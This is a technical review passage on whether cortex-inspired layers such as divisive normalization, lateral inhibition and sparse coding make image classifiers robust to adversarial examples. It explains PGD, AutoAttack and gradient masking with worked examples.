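# Divisive normalization, lateral inhibition and sparse coding layers as adversarial defenses

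## Adversarial examples and the three cortical mechanisms

Divisive normalization, lateral inhibition and sparse coding are computations that neuroscientists use to describe the visual cortex. Divisive normalization divides a neuron's response by a constant plus the pooled activity of other neurons. In lateral inhibition, neurons in the same layer suppress one another. A sparse code represents an image with a few active neurons out of many. Machine-learning researchers, mostly between 2018 and 2024, built such layers into image classifiers, expecting the layers to help resist adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Such a layer might move the network's decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, further from the input. Or it might only make the network's gradient harder for an attacker to use, in which case the adversarial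 examples still exist.

### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel and color channel, usually between 0 and 1. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example. It starts with an image x that the network correctly assigns to class c, a distance measure d, and a perturbation budget ε (epsilon). An adversarial example is any valid image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε that the network assigns to a different class. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one.

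The distance is nearly always measured with one of two norms. An l-infinity budget limits the largest change to any single number in the list, while an l2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small color photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, or 3,072 numbers each. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number by about 3% of the scale. Doing so gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74, which is also enough to switch three of the numbers from 0 to 1. Because the two norms permit such different changes, a robustness figure means little without its norm and budget. An l-infinity budget above 0.5 makes no sense, because the attacker could turn any picture into uniform gray, which no classifier could label.

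Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Evaluators measure it by counting the images for which their attack found no adversarial example. The result is an upper bound because a better attack can only lower it, so a high number can come from either a weak attack or a robust network.

Most attacks search with the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The gradient with respect to the input gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss fastest. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows it in repeated small steps:

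$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here y is the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. This is the l-infinity version, which uses the sign of the gradient because the steepest permitted step moves every pixel by the same amount. The operator Π clips the result so that no pixel is more than ε from its original value or outside the valid range. In the l2 version, the step follows the gradient, scaled to unit length, and Π projects the image back into a ball of radius ε around the original. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε.

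Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard tool, both for attacking networks and for training them. Adversarial training, in their formulation, is the problem

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and S for the set of perturbations within the budget. PGD approximates the inner maximum by finding a bad perturbation for each training image, and ordinary training then reduces the loss on the images that PGD produced. The method costs some accuracy on unaltered pictures. On CIFAR-10 a wide network that saw only clean images in training reached 95.2%, and the adversarially trained network reached 87.3%.

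That trained network's performance under attack depended heavily on what the attacker knew. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the weights and the details of any defense, and so can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker either uses only the network's outputs or builds adversarial examples on another network and hopes that they transfer. Mądry and colleagues tested both kinds of attack, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

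| Attack on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network (2017) | Network that supplied the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | the network itself (white-box) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | the network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | the network itself (white-box) | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | an independently trained copy (black-box) | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | a copy trained on clean images (black-box) | 86.0% |

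The network's accuracy was 86% on adversarial examples from the cleanly trained copy but 45.8% under a white-box attack, so testing only with the copy's examples would have overstated its robustness. The first thing to check in a claim about a brain-inspired layer is therefore which of these tests its designers ran.

PGD can overestimate robustness. Croce and Hein traced many inflated results to a badly chosen step size and a loss function whose gradient can vanish. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a large step of 2ε, halves it when the loss stops improving, and resumes from the best point so far. The third, FAB, is also a white-box attack. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers,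 robust accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes AutoAttack as a popular benchmark and applies it to 1,024 validation images for each model.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense. Croce and Hein see the lack of an automatic protocol as a main reason why evaluations go wrong. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue that no automatic protocol can be enough, because adaptive attacks need tuning by hand. They circumvented all thirteen defenses they tested from recent machine-learning conferences, including a layer that keeps only its largest activations. Nearly all of these defenses had already withstood some adaptive evaluation by their own designers, but the successful attacks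 were usually simpler than the ones the designers had tried. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Croce and Hein offer their automatic protocol, AutoAttack, only as a minimal test for new defenses. The case for hand-built attacks looks stronger for layers with feedback loops, thresholds or unusual denominators, because general-purpose attacks were not designed for these parts.

### What physiologists observed

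The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Each of its neurons has a receptive field, the patch of the visual scene where a stimulus can make it respond. In the simplest account, a V1 "simple cell" adds up the light in its receptive field using positive and negative weights, then fires in proportion to the result, or stays silent if the result is negative. An ordinary unit in an artificial network does much the same.

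Recordings depart from the weighted-sum account in several ways. Carandini, Heeger and Movshon (1997), in *Linearity and Normalization in Simple Cells of the Macaque Primary Visual Cortex*, point out that the weighted sum captures several basic aspects of the cells but doesn't explain why their response gain falls at high contrast. As the contrast of a striped pattern increases, the neuron responds more strongly at first, then levels off. Adding a second pattern in the same receptive field also changes the response. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, recorded from awake mice and found that the response to several stimuli together is typically smaller than the sum of the separate responses and often close to their average. The strength of the effect varied from neuron to neuron, with a spread similar to that in cats and macaques.

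Stimuli outside a V1 neuron's receptive field also affect its response, although they may not drive the neuron by themselves. As a pattern grows, the neuron sums over more of it, until the pattern extends into the surrounding region and the response drops, an effect called surround suppression. *Corticocortical feedback increases the spatial extent of normalization* describes how the region over which the neuron sums grows when contrast is low. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that the suppression also differs between cortical layers in its spatial scale, tuning and timing. An artificial layer that applies one pooling rule to every unit is therefore a considerable simplification.

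The third observation is that only a few neurons in a large population respond strongly at any one moment. An experimenter can produce saturation and surround suppression in one cell with one grating, whereas sparseness is a property of a whole population responding to natural scenes. Much of its appeal came from a theory about what images are like.

### The first models

Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, introduced the divisive normalization model, which kept the weighted sum and added mutual inhibition among the cells. The inhibition scaled each response by the overall contrast of the stimulus. The model explained significantly more measurements than the weighted sum alone. Sawada and Petrov (2017), in *The divisive normalization model of V1 neurons*, credited the model with accounting for a wide range of single-cell recordings and set out to compare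 its predictions with the data comprehensively. Most of the early evidence came from gratings and other artificial stimuli. *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* reports a version that works on arbitrary images. It predicted macaque responses to natural pictures better than models without divisive normalization, but not as well as a deep convolutional network.

Researchers have since described normalization in smell, hearing, attention and decision-making, and many of them call it a canonical computation, meaning one that the brain repeats in many places. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* treats it as a description of what neurons compute, which various mechanisms could implement. Normalization is therefore easy to copy into software, but a network with such a layer may share only the formula with the cortex.

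In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field based sparse coding on the conjecture that a few elements from a large set are enough to describe any natural image. They trained an algorithm to reconstruct patches of 16 by 16 pixels while using few active elements. The patches came from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patches, the 192 learned elements had become localized, oriented and selective for a particular scale, like the receptive fields of simple cells. Principal components analysis, a standard way of compressing data, does not produce such elements from similar patches. The learned elements were somewhat stubbier than real receptive fields, with a length about 1.3 times their width, compared with about 2 in physiological measurements. The model also did not explain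 other properties of simple cells, such as their preference for a direction of motion.

Rozell and colleagues turned sparse coding into a circuit in 2008 with the locally competitive algorithm, or LCA. Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2012), in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, describe it as a recurrent network that approximates an input with a few nonzero coefficients from a dictionary. Its units inhibit one another in proportion to the overlap between their receptive fields, so when two units could explain the same edge, the better match tends to silence the other. This lateral inhibition produces a sparse code, whereas inhibition between cells in Heeger's model produces normalization. The three mechanisms overlap considerably, and a defense that uses one often includes part of another.

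### Why anyone expected protection

Suppose a unit sums n inputs with weights of equal size w, some positive and some negative. An attacker who raises each positively weighted input by ε and lowers each negatively weighted input by ε increases the sum by εwn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel add up to a large change in the sum.

All three mechanisms seem to offer a way of stopping this, because suppressing weak or badly matched responses should also suppress small perturbations. Under normalization, a strong image raises the denominator, so a small extra drive moves the response less. Surround suppression should cancel a disturbance that covers a neuron's receptive field and its surroundings evenly. In a sparse code, a response below the threshold becomes exactly zero and goes no further. Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity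 and robustness of sparse coding networks*, describe competition as weakening a neuron's response to any stimulus that does not line up with its preferred pattern. An attacker would then have to use perturbations that look more like real features of images, which ought to be larger or easier to see.

Each mechanism has a weakness that an attacker could exploit. Under divisive normalization, gain is higher at low contrast than at high contrast, so normalization may amplify a perturbation in a flat region such as a patch of sky. Surround suppression cancels uniform patterns, but an attacker can use an uneven one. In sparse coding, a threshold removes responses well below it, but a small perturbation can switch on a unit just under the threshold, which then changes the responses of competing units.

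Cortex evolved amid sensor noise, shifting light and cluttered scenes, none of which adapts to the animal's own wiring. The sparse coding model makes a similar assumption by treating whatever its dictionary cannot reconstruct as unstructured Gaussian noise, whereas adversarial perturbations are structured. If ±ε changes reach the unit described above with random signs, they mostly cancel, typically shifting its sum by about εw√n. With 3,072 inputs, an attacker who chooses the signs can shift the sum about 55 times as far under the same l-infinity budget. A layer could therefore remove random noise very well and still let through most of the perturbation an optimizer finds, so good results on noisy or blurred photographs don't establish adversarial robustness. Testing for that requires an attacker who knows the layer's equations and designs the perturbation around them.

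## Changing the decision boundary or only rescaling the gradient

High robust accuracy can come from a robust network or a weak attack. A classifier with two inputs is small enough that we can work out which by arithmetic.

### The distance to the boundary

Take a linear classifier that computes a score s = w·x + b and picks one class when s is positive and the other when s is negative. Its boundary is the set of inputs where s = 0. Suppose s is positive and the attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging change moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight, which reduces the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, or l1 norm of w. The l-infinity distance to the boundary, or margin, is therefore

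$$d_\infty = \frac{|s|}{\|w\|_1}$$

With w = (0.5, −0.25) and s = 0.3, the l1 norm is 0.75 and the distance is 0.4. Lowering the first input by 0.4 reduces the score by 0.2, and raising the second by 0.4 reduces it by the remaining 0.1. Under an l2 budget, the l2 norm of w replaces the l1 norm, and the distance is about 0.54.

With more than two classes, the classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and each other class has its own boundary with the correct one. *DeepFool* (2015) shows that for linear classifiers, the smallest perturbation that changes the class projects the image onto the nearest of these boundaries. Networks are not linear, so the DeepFool attack treats the network as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the class changes. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses an l-infinity version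 of the attack to estimate margins.

### Pure rescaling

If a layer multiplies the whole score by 0.001, the weights become (0.0005, −0.00025) and the score becomes 0.0003. The distance to the decision boundary is still 0.4, because the weights and the score shrink by the same factor. The gradient is a thousand times smaller, but PGD takes the same steps because it uses only the gradient's sign or, in the l2 version, its direction. An attack that added the raw gradient to the image would barely change it, and an evaluator who ran only that attack could wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

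Multiplying by 1000 causes more trouble. The score is now 300 and the distance is still 0.4. Attacks usually try to raise the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−s)) when the correct class is the positive one. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{w}{1+e^{s}}$$

At s = 300, the factor 1/(1 + e^s) is about 5 × 10⁻¹³¹. The smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the factor underflows to zero. The sign of the gradient is then also zero, so PGD stays where it started, even though the decision boundary has not moved.

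Rounding distorts the gradient well before it vanishes. With several classes, the cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. The correct class has weight p − 1, where p is the probability the network gives it, and each rival class is weighted by its own probability. Once the correct logit leads by about 17, p rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the correct class drops out of the sum. The rivals' terms remain nonzero until the lead reaches roughly 100. Between these two leads, the attack's gradient raises the rival logits but has no term that lowers the correct one.

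Croce and Hein found this problem in a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss barely lowered its accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant, which cannot change any decision, made PGD's estimate of robustness much more accurate. The network classified 81.3% of clean images correctly. With an l-infinity budget of 0.031, its accuracy was 79.7% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 40.2% under the full AutoAttack. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.2%, so the masking had not inflated their claim by much, and the network was moderately robust despite its unusable gradient.

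One remedy is to attack the difference between logits directly, which avoids the exponential. Croce and Hein also divided that difference by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so that rescaling the network leaves the loss unchanged. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, kept the cross-entropy loss and rescaled the logits before computing it. They measure the floating-point error relative to the size of the gradient term that the attack needs. The error depends on the gap between the top two logits, so an earlier version of their method divided all logits by that gap. In the example, this changes a score of 300 to 1 and the vanishing factor to 0.27.

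The 2025 version replaces the lead of 1 with a value t derived from the theory. For two classes, the useful term is proportional to t/(1 + e^t), which peaks near t = 1.28 and is about 3% lower at t = 1, so the change helps little in that case. Yu and colleagues report that the new version produces stronger attacks than the older losses on three image datasets, including CIFAR-10.

### Correct gradients that lead nowhere

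A gradient can be exactly right at the image and useless a short distance away. Add a fine ripple to the original score:

$$s(x) = 0.5x_1 - 0.25x_2 + b + 0.01\sin(1000x_1)$$

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01. If the linear part is still 0.3, the distance to the boundary lies between 0.387 and 0.413. But the ripple's derivative varies between −10 and 10, so it is usually much larger in magnitude than the 0.5 that comes from the weight. The gradient for the first input changes sign each time that input moves by about 0.003, which is less than one brightness level in an ordinary image. PGD therefore moves the first input up or down almost at random, even though the gradient is computed without arithmetic error.

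Training can produce a similar effect. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) finds that adversarial training can sharply curve the loss surface around the data points, so that a single-step attack lands on a harmless image. It plots the loss of two such networks along their own gradients and along an adversarial direction taken from a different network. Close to the image, the gradient can point away from the larger increase in loss. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) finds that FGSM raises the loss about as much as PGD early in training, but much less later. Networks trained on PGD examples did not develop this sharp curvature.

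A small random step before the gradient step often helps the attacker leave the region where the gradient is distorted. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes such an attack, which outperformed FGSM on two adversarially trained networks even though the random step used part of the perturbation budget.

An extra layer in front of a classifier can also mask the gradient, even if all its operations are smooth. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser had a skip connection, a path that carries the image around the intermediate layers and normally helps gradients flow. They froze the classifier and adversarially trained only the denoiser, for at most one epoch at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁶.

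PGD with 50 steps and five random restarts lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, whereas an attack that approximated the gradient on the backward pass succeeded nearly every time. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical anomalies, so underflow is unlikely to explain why PGD failed. They also combined three models with these front ends and picked one at random for each query. With an adversarially trained classifier behind the front ends, the CIFAR-10 ensemble's accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

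Leaving thresholds, rounding and randomness out of a cortical front end removes the familiar causes of gradient masking, but the network may still resist only standard gradient attacks.

### Kinds of gradient masking

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) adopt an earlier definition under which a defense masks gradients if it "does not have useful gradients" for generating adversarial examples. They use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" when the defense's design necessarily causes the problem, rather than the network learning misleading gradients during training. They distinguish three kinds of obfuscated gradients and give an attack for each.

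- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because the defense contains a non-differentiable step or is numerically unstable, like the score of 300. The attacker runs the network normally but substitutes a smooth approximation for the troublesome layer when computing the gradient. If a front end returns roughly the image it received, the identity function will do. Making the substitution in the forward pass as well worked much worse against some defenses, and not at all against others.
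- **Stochastic gradients** change from one run to the next because the defense uses random numbers. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very deep computations, typically a loop that feeds its output back in as input. The attacker rewrites the problem in other variables, so that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop. A recurrent layer such as LCA could run into the same difficulty, since it reaches its sparse code by repeated updates.

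Some designers mask gradients deliberately, as with the k-winners-take-all activation, which makes the network's output jump when its input changes slightly. More often the masking seems unintentional. Athalye and colleagues examined nine ICLR 2018 defenses that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 0.031.

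### When the margin really grows

In the linear example, a layer helps only if it raises |s| relative to the l1 norm of the weights. Halving both weights while adjusting b to keep the score at 0.3 doubles the distance to the decision boundary from 0.4 to 0.8, but if the score is halved too, the distance stays at 0.4.

The same reasoning extends to a network, except that the gradient can vary with the input. Let m be the correct logit minus the largest other logit, and let K be the largest l1 norm of m's gradient within the budget. A perturbation of size ε within the budget can change m by at most εK. So if m/K exceeds the budget, no adversarial example exists within it. Rescaling the logits multiplies m and K by the same factor, so it doesn't change the guarantee.

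The formula gives only a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. In the rippled example, the l1 norm of the gradient can reach 10.75, so the bound is 0.028, but the true distance is at least 0.387. A large K therefore doesn't prove that a network is fragile. A small gradient at the image doesn't prove that the network is robust either, because K has to bound the gradient over the whole region that the attacker can reach.

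Designers of defenses have often aimed for a small input-output Jacobian, the matrix containing the derivative of every output with respect to every input. The intuition is reasonable, since an output with small derivatives should change little when the input does. But the size of the Jacobian depends on the scale of the outputs, and on whether "output" means the logits or the probabilities. Here are the three versions of the linear classifier, with the probability of the correct class computed as 1/(1 + e^(−s)):

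| Score multiplied by | Score | Derivative of the score (first input) | Derivative of the probability (first input) | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 | 0.000125 | 0.4 |
| 1000 | 300 | 500 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹²⁸ | 0.4 |

Both rescalings leave the decision boundary unchanged. They shrink the derivative of the probability, one by making the classifier unsure about every input and the other by making it certain.

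Measuring the Jacobian at a single image also doesn't show how far away the decision boundary is. In a two-class problem, the probability of the correct class falls from nearly 1 at a confidently classified image to one half at the boundary. If the probability is flat at the image, it must fall more steeply somewhere along the way. The derivative at the image doesn't show whether that drop begins 0.01 or 0.4 away, and an attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) could reach the drop only in the first case.

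Shaping the Jacobian during training does not guarantee robustness either. Croce and Hein retrained Jacobian adversarially regularized networks, a 2020 defense with a reported robust accuracy of 15.5% on CIFAR-10, and measured 0.26% with AutoAttack.

### The saturating networks of 2017

An early brain-inspired defense had nearly all of these problems. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (Nayebi and Ganguli, 2017) started from dendrites, the branched fibers through which a neuron receives its inputs. Dendrites contain electrically active channels that behave like switches, and Nayebi and Ganguli estimate that these limit simple addition to tens or hundreds of inputs. If adversarial examples work because a network adds up thousands of small changes, a network of switches ought to resist them.

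They did not copy the dendrites. Instead they trained ordinary networks so that each unit would sit in a flat part of its activation function, where a small change in input produces almost no change in output. Their training loss included the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{l}\sum_{i} \phi_c(h_i^l)$$

where h is the summed input to unit i in layer l, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and φ_c grows with the unit's distance from a flat region. For the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, they used the slope of the function itself as φ_c. A network's input gradient is a product of weights and these slopes, so the training directly shrank the quantities that a gradient attack needs.

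On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a saturated sigmoid network kept 94.4% accuracy against FGSM with an l-infinity budget of 0.25, while an ordinary one fell to 0%. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.5%, compared with 83.8% for one trained on FGSM examples. Nayebi and Ganguli also tried iterative attacks, and in several cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7, as many as 30 million iterations failed to change the saturated network's answer. A method that also estimates second derivatives had not succeeded after 1,000 iterations in most cases, even on the images the network was least sure about.

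To explain this, Nayebi and Ganguli moved step by step from an image of one digit to an image of another and measured how fast the output probabilities changed. The ordinary network's output changed fairly smoothly, while the saturated network's output was flat for long stretches, with sharp peaks in its rate of change where the predicted class switched. They thought the flatness probably protected the network, because a gradient-based attacker would have difficulty crossing the flat stretches. This is a good reason to expect the attack to fail, but the flatness doesn't determine how far the peaks are from the starting image.

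They also found that images of different digits produced more widely separated patterns of activity inside the saturated network. This looks more like a larger margin, but the images themselves may still be close together, because a unit with a steep activation function can map two nearly identical images to opposite ends of its output range.

A few weeks later, in *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own sigmoid networks and networks of ReLUs (units that output zero for negative input) with the same penalty. Plain FGSM failed on these too. In the saturated sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images every entry was zero, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

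To correct this, they lowered the gain of the sigmoids (the factor that multiplies each unit's input) and computed the gradient on this softened copy of the network. For example, if a unit's summed input is 40, its output differs from 1 by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. 32-bit arithmetic rounds the output to exactly 1, so the usual formula for the slope (output times one minus output) gives zero. With a quarter of the gain, the output is 0.99995 and the slope is large enough to use. For the ReLU networks, where the problem arose in converting logits to probabilities, they scaled down the last layer's activations. In both cases they tested the resulting images on the original network.

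| MNIST network (2017) | Clean images | Plain FGSM | FGSM with corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge report that the accuracy of their own saturated sigmoid network fell from 96.6% to 1.7%, slightly below the ordinary network's 2.5%. Their saturated ReLU network kept 8.4%, but the attack took a single gradient step, and a repeated attack would probably have lowered that accuracy further.

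Brendel and Bethge's comment is limited because they had no access to the original code and could not rule out differences between their networks and Nayebi and Ganguli's. They claimed only that nobody had yet excluded a numerical explanation for the original networks' robustness, not that they had broken those networks. They also did not repeat the long iterative attacks. In the run of 30 million iterations the image kept changing, so its gradient cannot have been exactly zero throughout. Still, an iterative attack that follows rounding errors could run for a very long time without making progress, and one corrected step succeeded so easily that the numerical explanation is much more plausible than real robustness.

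Part of Nayebi and Ganguli's paper does concern the margin. Their saturated networks had heavy-tailed weights, with many values near zero and a few very large ones. For a fixed Euclidean length, such a weight vector has a smaller l1 norm than an evenly spread one, so a linear classifier can have a larger l-infinity distance to its boundary. In simulations with 20,000 inputs, the perturbation needed to cross the boundary, relative to the test image's average strength, was almost 40% larger with heavy-tailed weights than with normally distributed ones. Part of that gain comes from dividing by the image's average strength, which heavy tails also lower because the test image was itself one of the weight vectors. The mechanism is sound for a linear classifier, but in Brendel and Bethge's reproduction, which also had heavy-tailed weights, it was far too weak to protect the network against a single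 step along a usable gradient.

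## Divisive normalization

As a layer in an artificial network, Heeger's model usually takes the form

$$r_i = \frac{x_i^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j^{\,n}}$$

Here x_i is the drive to unit i, its weighted sum with negative values set to zero. The exponent n controls how steeply the response rises. The nonnegative weight w_ij sets how much unit j contributes to unit i's denominator, and the units with nonzero weights form unit i's normalization pool. The positive constant σ is called the semisaturation constant because a lone active unit with weight 1 in its own denominator reaches half its maximum response when its drive equals σ.

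Rawat, Heeger and Martiniani (2024), in *Unconditional stability of a recurrent neural circuit implementing divisive normalization*, use n = 2 and describe a feedback circuit whose activity can settle at exactly the value the formula gives. A designer can therefore either apply the formula in one step or run the circuit. Rawat and colleagues treat batch normalization and layer normalization, two standard components of deep networks, as special cases of the formula. Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024), in *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, keep the numerator linear and raise the whole denominator to a power. If that power is one half and the pool adds up squared drives, their response is the square root of the response of Rawat and colleagues' circuit.

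### How sensitive a normalized response is

Set n and all the pool weights to 1, so that r_i = x_i / S with S = σ + Σx_j. The quotient rule gives the Jacobian:

$$\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\delta_{ik} - r_i}{S}$$

where δ_ik is 1 if i and k are the same unit and 0 otherwise. For two units and σ = 1, the entries are as follows. Without the layer, each unit's sensitivity to its own input would be 1.

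| Drives (x₁, x₂) | S | Unit 1's sensitivity to its own input | Unit 2's sensitivity to its own input | Unit 1's sensitivity to unit 2's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| (0.1, 0) | 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.91 | −0.08 |

In the first row, the layer makes the active unit a hundred times less sensitive to its own input. The silent unit is only ten times less sensitive, and its input also reduces the active unit's response, so an attacker would do better to perturb the silent unit's input. In the last row, σ dominates the denominator, so the layer has little effect and weak inputs get almost no protection.

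Even the first row overstates the layer's protection, because the layer has also shrunk the signal by a factor of ten, from 9 to 0.9. Suppose the attacker raises the first drive from 9 to 9.09, a 1% increase in contrast. The response grows by only about 0.1%. If the attacker instead moves the same 0.09 from the first unit to the second, giving (8.91, 0.09), the denominator stays at 10 and the responses become 0.891 and 0.009. The first response falls by 1%, as its drive did. Divisive normalization suppresses changes in overall contrast much more than it suppresses the signal, but these changes are of little use to an attacker who wants a different class. Any change that keeps the pool's total constant passes through at full relative strength.

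When the drives are squared, a silent unit's slope becomes zero because x² is flat at zero. A lone active unit is most sensitive when its drive is about 0.58σ. A gradient attack then gets no information from a silent unit, although a large enough change would still switch that unit on.

### A shared denominator cannot change the predicted class

The two-unit example generalizes. Let h(u) be the activations of the earlier layers for an image u. Suppose the normalization layer divides all of them by one positive number D(u), which may depend on u in any way. Let F be the rest of the network, and suppose it is positively homogeneous, meaning that F(cr) = cF(r) for every c > 0.

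Networks of ReLU layers without biases have this property. Multiplying by a weight matrix preserves a factor c, and so does the ReLU, because max(0, ca) = c·max(0, a) for positive c. Average pooling, max pooling and a linear readout without a bias also preserve it. The logits with the normalization layer in place are therefore

$$F\!\left(\frac{h(u)}{D(u)}\right) = \frac{F(h(u))}{D(u)}$$

Every logit has been divided by the same positive number, so the largest one is still the largest. This is true of every image, including every perturbed image, so the network with the layer and the network without it have the same decision boundaries and the same adversarial examples under any norm and budget. (If the layer also squares the drives, the comparison is with a network that squares them and doesn't divide.)

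The two-unit example confirms this. If the classifier chooses the first class when r₁ > r₂, an l-infinity attacker starting from (9, 0) has to lower the first drive by 4.5 and raise the second by 4.5, with or without the layer.

The layer does change the gradient of r₁ − r₂, which at (9, 0) is (0.01, −0.19) with the layer and (1, −1) without it. The signs are the same, so an l-infinity attack takes the same step in both cases. An l2 attack follows the gradient's direction, so with the layer its step goes almost entirely toward raising the second drive. The true l2 distance to the boundary is about 6.4, but a single straight step in this direction needs a length of about 8.6 to cross it. The part of the gradient that runs through the denominator causes this error. That part is proportional to the margin, so it shrinks as the attack nears the boundary, and an attack that recomputes its gradient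 along the way can correct its direction. An evaluator who used only a one-step l2 attack would overestimate the distance by about a third.

The result compares two networks with identical weights. Training with the layer produces different weights, because the denominator changes the training gradients and the network's confidence, and those weights may be more or less robust. Any gain in robustness would come from the training, since an attacker could delete the layer at test time and attack the remaining network.

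### What makes the denominator matter

Real networks usually break one of the conditions. Add a bias b to a unit after the layer, and the unit becomes active when w·x > −b·D. The denominator now sets the unit's threshold, and the boundary moves. For the two-unit classifier at (9, 0), the l-infinity distances are:

| Rule for choosing the first class | Distance without the layer | Distance with the layer |
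|---|---|---|
| first response − second response > 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| first response − second response > 0.5 | 4.25 | 2 |
| first response − second response > −0.5 | 4.75 | 7 |

In the last row, the layer does move the boundary away from the input, but it also moves it closer to the other class. For an input at (0, 9), the same rule puts the boundary at a distance of 2 with the layer and 4.25 without it.

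Pools that differ between units have a similar effect. Suppose the first unit divides by 1 + x₁ and the second by 1 + x₁ + x₂, and the classifier again picks the larger response. The boundary is the curve x₂ = x₁ + x₁². The distance to the boundary grows from 4.5 to about 6.8 at (9, 0) and shrinks to about 2.2 at (0, 9). Convolutional networks generally fall under this case because a typical pool covers all the channels at one position. Each position therefore has its own denominator, and later layers that combine positions receive the responses in altered proportions.

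Applying a threshold after the division is more promising. With σ = 1 and every response below 0.05 set to zero, a disturbance that gives a unit a drive of 0.3 disappears if another unit in the pool has a drive of 9, because 0.3/10.3 is about 0.03. If the other unit is silent, the response is 0.23 and the disturbance gets through. Strong features therefore protect the network from small disturbances elsewhere in the pool, as long as the attacker can't push a unit over the threshold or weaken the strong feature.

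None of these changes favors robustness by itself. Whether the boundary ends up further from typical images depends on the weights learned in training, so this has to be tested experimentally.

### The Hebbian/anti-Hebbian network

The most informative experiment comes from Cekic, Bakiskan and Madhow (2022), in *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations*. They replaced the first six blocks of VGG-16 with blocks that apply a convolution with filters effectively scaled to unit length, then a ReLU, divisive normalization and a threshold. They kept batch normalization in the remaining blocks and trained the network on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs without noisy or adversarial images.

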